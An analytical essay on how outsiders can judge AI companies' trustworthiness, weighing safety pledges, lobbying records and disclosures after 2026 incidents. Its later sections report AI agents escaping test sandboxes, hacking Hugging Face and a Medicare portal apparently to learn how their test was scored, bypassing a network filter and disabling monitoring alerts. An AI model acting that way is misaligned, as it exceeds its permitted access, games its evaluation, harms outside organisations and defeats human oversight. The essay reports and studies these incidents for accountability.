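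Examining people's financial incentives can show which choices would profit them, but not whether they make those choices for the money. Losing $1 billion would not change how a person with $20 billion lives, and such a person may care more about status, winning or a mission. Sarah Kreps told NPR that the new wealth would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" at Anthropic. The NDTV column warns that if the seven founders reinforce each other's convictions, the result could be as precarious for the public as Zuckerberg's one-man rule at Meta. The founders argue that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones, which is also the profitable course. They may sincerely believe the argument, but nobody can test their sincerity while acting on it also makes them money.

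Actions that go against a company's financial interests are the most informative. In the founders' letter that opens its prospectus, Anthropic says that it held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But banks and insurers may pay for a reputation for caution, so the net sacrifice could be smaller than it sounds. An outsider who has already estimated what each option was worth to the company is less easily misled by its own account of the sacrifice.

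Safety can also be profitable. Suppose a company delays a release by two months, at a cost of $1 billion, to run extra tests that cut the chance of a serious failure from 6% to 1%. If a failure would cost the company $30 billion in lost contracts, the tests are worth 5% of that, or $1.5 billion, and even a selfish company should wait. If a failure would instead cost the company $10 billion and the public $100 billion, the tests would save the public $5 billion on average, but they are worth only $500 million to the company, which would do better financially to release without them.

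Competition makes the second case more likely, because a company that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In November 2026, Altman described the rivalry as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad, according to NPR. Business customers can penalise a company for failures that hurt them. When most of the harm would fall on other people, anyone relying on the company to wait needs a regulator, an overseer without a stake, or good evidence that its leaders will accept the loss.

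## Checking stated values and safety commitments against the record

Leaders who say they would accept a loss for safety have usually made promises before, and some of those promises later became hard to keep. AI companies have made dozens of promises since 2023 to governments, staff and the public, and an outsider can compare each one with what the company later did. General statements of values are harder to check, and research on other industries suggests they deserve little weight.

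### What advertised values predict

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) examined the websites of S&P 500 companies. About 85% had a section on their culture, and about 70% listed integrity or respect among their values. The study found no relationship between advertising a value and company performance. It also used surveys in which employees rated their managers, including on whether the managers' actions matched their words. Companies with high ratings were more productive and more profitable.

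The study measured business results, so it doesn't prove that the companies advertising integrity lacked it. But if advertised integrity had reflected integrity inside the company, it should have predicted performance, as the employees' ratings did. The ratings are also limited, because they came from companies that had applied to join a list of good employers. The economists also found that listed companies sustained integrity less well than private ones.

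Pledges that sound more definite can be just as empty. In August 2019, 181 American chief executives in the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, signed a statement committing their companies to customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said it had not gone to the board for approval. A chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company was run would normally have asked the board first.

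A follow-up paper, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), found that most of the publicly traded signatories still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first at the end of 2020. When shareholders proposed ways to carry out the statement, most companies replied that signing it had not required any changes. They may have meant that they already treated all stakeholders well. Even so, a pledge that leaves its signatories free to carry on as before is weak evidence of how they will behave.

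### How to keep a ledger of commitments

A ledger of commitments is a table that an outsider starts when a company makes a promise and updates when the company revises that promise. The entry below is for a promise about computing power ("compute") that OpenAI made in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", for "superintelligence alignment" |
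| Date | 5 July 2023, so the four years end in July 2027 |
| What would break it | Giving this work less than a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 |
| Who checks | Nobody outside the company |
| Later revisions | In 2024 OpenAI described the promise as covering safety work across the whole company |
| Outcome so far | OpenAI says it is keeping the promise, while people familiar with the team say it never got close to 20% |

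The third row is the most useful, and it should be filled in before anyone knows how things turned out. Otherwise, critics can reinterpret the promise to include whatever the company failed to do, or the company can narrow it to whatever it did. If nobody can describe what would break a promise, nobody can show that the company broke it, and the company deserves no credit for keeping it. Words such as "aim" and "expect" often make a promise untestable in this way. Saving a copy of the original page also helps, because companies edit their websites.

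Companies can keep such records themselves. Anthropic has a page, last updated in July 2026, that lists its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about them. A page like this saves outsiders a lot of searching, but the company chooses what goes on it.

### Scoring sixteen companies on their White House commitments

Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16.

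The commitments included no test of compliance, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators taken from the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. About half of the final scores were 1, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The commitments were vague enough that careful readers often disagreed about whether a company had kept them.

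The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Meta and Amazon scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. xAI has no score because it never signed.

| Commitment | Average of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
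| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
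| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average score of 17% for securing weights, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed table gives 23%, with ten at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the summary and full marks in the table. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

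These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on security may have excellent protections it chose not to describe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing security in full could weaken it. They also point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without making theft easier.

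A high score can also be misleading. Most companies got the full score for marking AI-made audio and images, but many, including Anthropic, made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, but the scoring method excluded press reports and leaks that might have counted against the company.

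The companies sometimes judged their own compliance generously. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues rejected this because the commitment concerned information beyond public disclosure. The promises were also narrow at first, because the original seven signatories made them only for models more powerful than any then on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could have ignored them without breaking its word.

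### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made its 20% promise when it announced Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, within days of both leaders' departures.

That month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that executives had repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in OpenAI if they spoke openly. They disagreed about whether the shortage had existed from the start or had worsened after the board tried to remove Altman. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to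 Kahn's questions. Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team had received 5% of that amount every year while the company's total capacity doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI would still have kept its promise, though many people who heard "20%" would have expected far more.

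In July 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or what percentage it was dedicating instead (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20% to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He said the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, but he didn't say how much computing OpenAI had devoted to this work. Altman also wrote online that the resources were for safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

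OpenAI is partly right about this. In its 2023 announcement, it did not reserve the computing power for a single team, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". But it dedicated the 20% to aligning superintelligence, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. By 2024 OpenAI was counting all safety work towards the promise, which made it much easier to keep. The company has until July 2027 to keep the original promise, and nobody outside it can say whether it has done so yet. OpenAI had also led people to expect that this research would get substantial resources promptly, and if Kahn's sources are right, that did not happen.

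### Google's late documentation

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These include a promise to be transparent with the public about how they assess and manage the risks of their most capable models. Google had also promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models.

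On 25 March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. Twenty-two days later it published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests. The first version was six pages long and gave few details about dangerous capabilities. A fuller one followed at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

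Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. In April it had said that the March release was "experimental" and that documentation would come when the model became generally available. Neither set of commitments sets a deadline, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold some sensitive information, so Google did not clearly break either set.

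The explanation is still weak, because a dangerous model can do as much harm under an experimental label. If the label suspends the duty to publish, a company can postpone its report for as long as it likes. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025, which suggests that it took the criticism seriously or at least wanted to avoid more of it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

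Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models and a pause in training if the safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic dropped the requirement to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Instead, it now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and independent reviewers examine them. The reports give outsiders more information, but they don't oblige the company to stop if the risks are serious.

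Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would build all the most advanced models, and the public might be no safer. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Its leaders hoped then that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law. Rivals did publish similar policies, but no government required them to pause, so the company can fairly say that it had learned something since then.

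Anthropic's pledge to pause mattered only because it might require the company to stop when others would not. Even if the company's explanation is sincere, the pledge lost all its value for anyone who had relied on it for that reason.

Anthropic's list of commitments describes the change as an update "to reflect our current understanding of AI", but does not mention that the company dropped its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

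### Telling a change of mind from a broken promise

Revising a safety policy is poor evidence of bad faith on its own, because companies need to revise policies to correct mistakes. How a company makes the revision is more informative.

A company that changes a commitment should announce the change before it takes effect, in a place where people who relied on the commitment will see it. If outsiders have to discover the change by comparing two documents, that suggests the company expected them to object.

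An AI organisation that withdraws a safety promise should give reasons that refer to something it has learned since making the promise. It should also say what would make it restore the promise, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its reasons are excuses.

Approval for changing a commitment should come from people who don't profit from the change. Most signatories of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose did not get approval even from their own boards. At an AI company, the people who want to launch a product should not be the only ones who decide whether a rule against launching it still applies.

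The timing of a dropped promise is the hardest of these signs for a company to fake. A promise only restricts a company when it forbids something the company wants to do, so a company that drops the promise at that point was never restricted by it.

| | OpenAI's computing power | Google's documentation | Anthropic's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None until senators asked | None before the release | Published new policy, though its list of commitments omits the pause |
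| Reasons | Denies that the promise changed | Release was experimental | Stopping alone would not help while rivals continued |
| Who approved | Executives refused the team's requests | Not public | Board, after consulting the trust, under the policy's rules |
| Timing | While the team was asking for chips | At a release the promise seemed to cover | Six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview |

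Anthropic does best on notice, reasons and approval. Its timing is harder to defend because, although it had not said that any model required a pause, its models were improving quickly and the requirement was becoming more likely to apply. OpenAI does worst because it denies having changed its promise, so it cannot give reasons for the change.

### The case that Anthropic is untrustworthy

In November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, a critic published a long list of the company's changes of position. The critic concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy and urged its staff to press for stronger governance. Some of the charges are much stronger than others.

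One of the best-known claims about Anthropic's commitments is that Dario Amodei promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. According to one critic, two early investors came away from conversations with him believing this. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed rival models on most common tests. Some employees have said that holding back was a general strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. Without the exact words, an assessor can't record a breach, only that investors believed in a promise the company later said it had not made. This is a good reason to get future promises in writing.

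Two changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are stronger evidence against the company because the old and new texts can be compared. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safety tests for each level of capability before training models at the level below it. It removed this promise in October 2024 without announcing the removal, and acknowledged it only in the notes to a later version. In May 2025 it narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer covered theft of model weights by some employees with access to the systems handling them. A week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that level of security.

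The critic also argues that if Anthropic were simply learning, some revisions would make its promises stricter and others looser. If honest revisions were equally likely to go either way, the chance that six in a row would all loosen the rules would be one in 64. This calculation overstates the case, because the critic went looking for promises that Anthropic had loosened and gave less space to additions such as new reporting. The revisions also aren't independent, because competition influences all of them. But an outsider judging whether Anthropic will resist competitive pressure can't excuse the revisions because of that pressure.

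Several readers objected. One, who disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, said "untrustworthy" was too crude a label without a standard of comparison, such as other AI companies or companies in general, and wanted fewer claims with better support. Another thought it was a mistake to trust or distrust a company at all, since it consists of people with different powers and views. He believed Anthropic had probably been right to push the frontier, but said its leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting that they wouldn't. An employee on Anthropic's alignment team replied that he had private information pointing the other way and kept a written list of things that would make him resign, though outsiders cannot check the information or the list.

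Some of the critic's other claims rest on unnamed sources and should count only as allegations. The critic withdrew a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after learning that it was someone else's recollection. This reflects well on the critic's honesty but poorly on the original research.

The objection about standards is right, but a more specific charge still holds. Anthropic has repeatedly loosened written safety rules as they became burdensome, sometimes without saying so. The critic had also asked readers whether Anthropic's leaders would keep their promises if that meant falling behind in the race. Three months later, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge and gave competition as the reason. The critic's question counts for more than the same charge made afterwards, because the critic could not have chosen it to fit what happened.

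### A promise kept at a cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence on the other side. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

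The Pentagon said that it had no intention of using Claude illegally, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. That principle is reasonable in a democracy, and a person can accept it and still treat Anthropic's refusal as evidence of whether the company kept to its stated limits when a powerful customer pressed it to drop them.

Doing so hurt Anthropic commercially, though the contract itself was small beside its annualised revenue of about $14 billion. The supply chain risk label was a much greater threat, because it could force companies that work for the Pentagon to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic also lost ground to its closest competitor, OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks breaking down and said its contract contained similar limits.

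The refusal is much stronger evidence than any statement of values, though an untrustworthy company might have refused too. Many of Anthropic's researchers care about these limits and could easily find work elsewhere, and some customers admire a company that stands up to the government. But a company interested only in money would probably have looked for vaguer wording that both sides could accept.

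This evidence is strongest for promises of the same kind. The limits were specific, and both sides knew exactly what the Pentagon was asking for. By contrast, a promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on test results that only the company may see, so the company could break it without anyone else noticing. Amodei also justified the limit on autonomous weapons partly by saying that today's models are not reliable enough. A ledger should record that condition, because Anthropic could lift the limit without contradicting itself once its models improve.

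Other companies have loosened their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, saying that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Google's reason resembles the one Anthropic gave for dropping the pause, since both companies pointed to competitors they trusted less than themselves.

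### Public support for regulation and private lobbying

Executives who ask for regulation can gain a reputation for responsibility without any rule binding them. Their response to particular bills is more revealing. California's SB 1047 was an early test. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue those that did not. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

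| Company | What its leaders have said | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models | Lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 asked for federal rules to override state laws |
| Anthropic | In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory tests and audits | Won changes that weakened SB 1047 without formally supporting it, then endorsed a narrower California law in 2025 |
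| Google | Its chief executive called AI "too important not to regulate" in 2020 | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules to override state laws |
| Meta | Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that government should support both innovation and safeguards | Opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and funded campaigns against state AI rules |
| xAI | Musk has long called for a regulator | Musk backed SB 1047, while xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code |

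A company can support regulation and oppose a bad bill without hypocrisy. OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would drive talent out of California and that safety rules belonged at the federal level. An outsider can test an argument like this by asking what wording the company proposed instead, and whether it supported a bill that contained that wording. Altman has also changed his position openly. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", nearly the opposite of what he had asked for two years earlier.

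Anthropic's record on SB 1047 remains in dispute. It asked that the state be allowed to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, arguing that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. By one critic's count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not ask him to sign it. An employee who answered the critic said the company had been trying to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could. The governor vetoed the bill, which makes this explanation hard to test, but a company that wanted the weaker bill had good reason to support it plainly at the end.

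In June 2025 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, wrote that fines under New York's RAISE Act were "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. Clark's claim was misleading, because few small companies could spend that much.

Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 in September 2025 is modest evidence in its favour. The law mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already published a framework. Support for a law that forced the company to do something new would have been stronger evidence.

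SB 53 changes how an outsider should read safety promises, because it requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under it and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. California can fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in the framework, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic to keep any promise that appears only in the policy.

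## Judging products, incidents and responses to danger

Customers see an AI company's finished product and occasionally read about an accident, but they rarely see whether the company keeps its safety promises while it trains and tests a model. A product's behaviour, the number of accidents and the company's response to them are separate matters, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. A polite chatbot may come from a laboratory with poor security. A company may have few accidents because it is careful or because it runs few risky tests. After an accident, it may warn the victims at once or not tell them at all.

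### What a well-behaved product can show

Anyone can test a product, and researchers can put the same thousand questions to several chatbots and repeat the test after every update. The results are good evidence, for or against a company, of how it treats its users. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

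Good results are much weaker evidence about internal testing, because the company's testers often work with different systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes its worst incident of 2026, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had also switched off its "production classifiers", the guardrails that protect its public products. He thinks they might have prevented the attack.

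A company can reasonably switch off a model's guardrails during testing, because it cannot otherwise measure what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed them. But the company must then rely on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm. Customers cannot judge how well OpenAI isolates and monitors its models from the quality of ChatGPT's guardrails.

Anthropic, too, was cautious about what it sold but made serious mistakes in work that no customer saw. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. From that month, some of its own security tests went wrong, and its models broke into real organisations.

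### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the outside world. The agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

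Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Marcus says they were looking for the answers to their test, while METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but in a way it had not allowed. Researchers call this misaligned behaviour.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack on Hugging Face for several days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a timeline in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, though it is partly guesswork. He thinks the escape attempts began on 9 July and the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown intruder had broken in. OpenAI worked out between 18 and 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and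 said so publicly on 21 July.

Mowshowitz argues that the model had not tried hard to hide from OpenAI and that the company "just didn't look". He quotes a post saying that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system it used to evaluate models. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since admitted that it failed to monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission is stronger evidence than the timeline because making it was against OpenAI's interest.

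### Comparing when companies knew and when they told

The time between an intrusion and the first warning to its victim has two parts:

total delay = time until the company notices + time until it tells.

The time a company takes to detect an intrusion mostly reflects its ability, and the time it then takes to report it mostly reflects its integrity. A company that finds an intrusion after two months and reports it the next day has poor monitoring but has behaved honestly, while one that waits two months to report what it found has withheld information from the victim, however good its monitoring.

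| Incident | Began | Company knew | Told those affected | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 18–20 July | By 21 July | The break-in was, but not who did it |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Probably after the July attack | 10 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public statement on 30 July | No, press coverage followed on 31 July |

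OpenAI took seven to nine days to notice the Hugging Face attack and at most three more to announce its part in it. The disclosure was fast, but OpenAI deserves only limited credit for that. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was investigating, so OpenAI could not count on staying anonymous.

The Australian case looks worse. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. How long OpenAI waited depends on when it found out. In its lawsuit, California states that OpenAI and others identified intrusions into foreign government health databases after the Hugging Face attack. If that includes the Medicare portal, at least 25 of the 84 days passed before anyone noticed, and OpenAI waited at most 59 days before telling the government. Even a few weeks would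 be a long wait. For comparison, under European data protection law, which does not govern this case, organisations generally have 72 hours after they learn of a personal data breach to tell the regulator.

The severity of the Medicare intrusion is also unclear. California describes databases "storing sensitive health information", while the radio journalist Rachael Myrow describes a health statistics portal in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). Such a portal may hold no data about identifiable patients, so an outsider should not assume that the agent obtained medical records.

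Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first break-in happened in April, the public heard of it 91 to 120 days later, compared with 84 days in the Medicare case. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins before the press reported them, and seemingly before any victim had traced them to the company. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when journalists and regulators were bound to ask every AI company about similar cases. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

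NPR reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have. An outsider can count the admission in Meta's favour, but needs to know when the intrusion happened, when it was discovered and when the victims were warned before comparing Meta's response with the others.

NPR does not name Google among the companies with such incidents, but absence from a short news report isn't evidence of a clean record. Google may have contained its models better, or it may have run fewer dangerous tests, monitored its models less closely or said less about what it found.

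### What OpenAI changed after the attack

A company's response to an accident can show whether it has understood the cause. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because stronger containment would not stop a model from looking for another way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) discusses gaps in the company's safeguards during internal tests and difficult tasks "without a safe exit". The company promised better isolation and monitoring, and more resources to intervene quickly.

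Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' own written reasoning, while METR's report quotes it. Outsiders need that reasoning to judge a company's diagnosis, since otherwise they have only the company's interpretation of it.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The new safeguards had therefore failed to contain every agent, but OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account by 25 September. In July, OpenAI had learned of its agents' attack only after the victim raised the alarm. Its monitoring had probably improved since then, but this is only one quick response,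 and sending queries to a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business, OpenAI Group, on 16 November 2026. He had served the company with a subpoena at the end of September. His claims appear in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Everything in it is an allegation, apart from facts that OpenAI has admitted.

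Bonta first claims that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, tested them without the usual protections in an environment with known flaws, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Mowshowitz likewise says there had been months of earlier escapes and published warnings. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". These views are compatible, because OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would reach outside systems again without imagining hundreds of them attacking one company together.

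The claim that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive bears most directly on its trustworthiness. According to Bonta, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models in secure sandboxes under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI's admission about monitoring supports him. To decide how misleading the statements were, a reader would need to compare the exact wording of each one with what OpenAI's staff knew on the day it was made. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people, so a win for Bonta would not prove that anyone at OpenAI lied.

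The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which reportedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. But a loss of control might also be an agent that reached a forbidden website and did nothing there, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. The figure was also given without the total number of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be 8% of 1,000 runs but 0.008% of a million, and OpenAI runs agents in very large numbers.

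The real number could also be higher than 80. In early October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If agents can do this, a count based on alerts will miss some of the most important escapes. Bonta alleges that agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

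Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about.

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing further incidents.

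Pusateri has a point about other companies. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. He may have chosen it because its attack was the largest or because he thinks it cooperated least. Similar failures at other companies make OpenAI look less unusual, but they do not rebut the charge that it misdescribed its own tests.

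The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, repayment of money that people or organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each person who relied on a misleading statement. An order requiring better monitoring would probably matter more than either penalty.

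No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter the following Sunday, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The case was then still at its first stage. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That would help outsiders whoever wins, but a settlement could keep much of the evidence private.

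### What pauses and withheld releases are worth as evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped profitable work, citing safety. How much each act counts as a costly signal depends on its real cost, whether outsiders could check it, and any pressure the company was under at the time.

| Act | Cost | Who could verify it | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | A short delay to coming models | Staff, or investigators later | Strong |
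| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Possibly large, as it set no end date | Staff, or investigators later | Strong |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Extra sales over the existing Astra | Anyone could see the missing release, but not the test results | Strong |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training (August) | Several weeks of part of its training | Staff, or investigators later | Strong |
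| Anthropic withholds Mythos (April) | General sales of its best model | Anyone could see the restriction, and partners could try the model | Weaker |

OpenAI's August pause applied to models it meant to release and covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It still had to pay for its computers during that time, but it could use them for other work. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI announced the pause four weeks after admitting the Hugging Face attack. A company that cared only about money might well have paused too, because a second attack by the same agents would have been disastrous in court.

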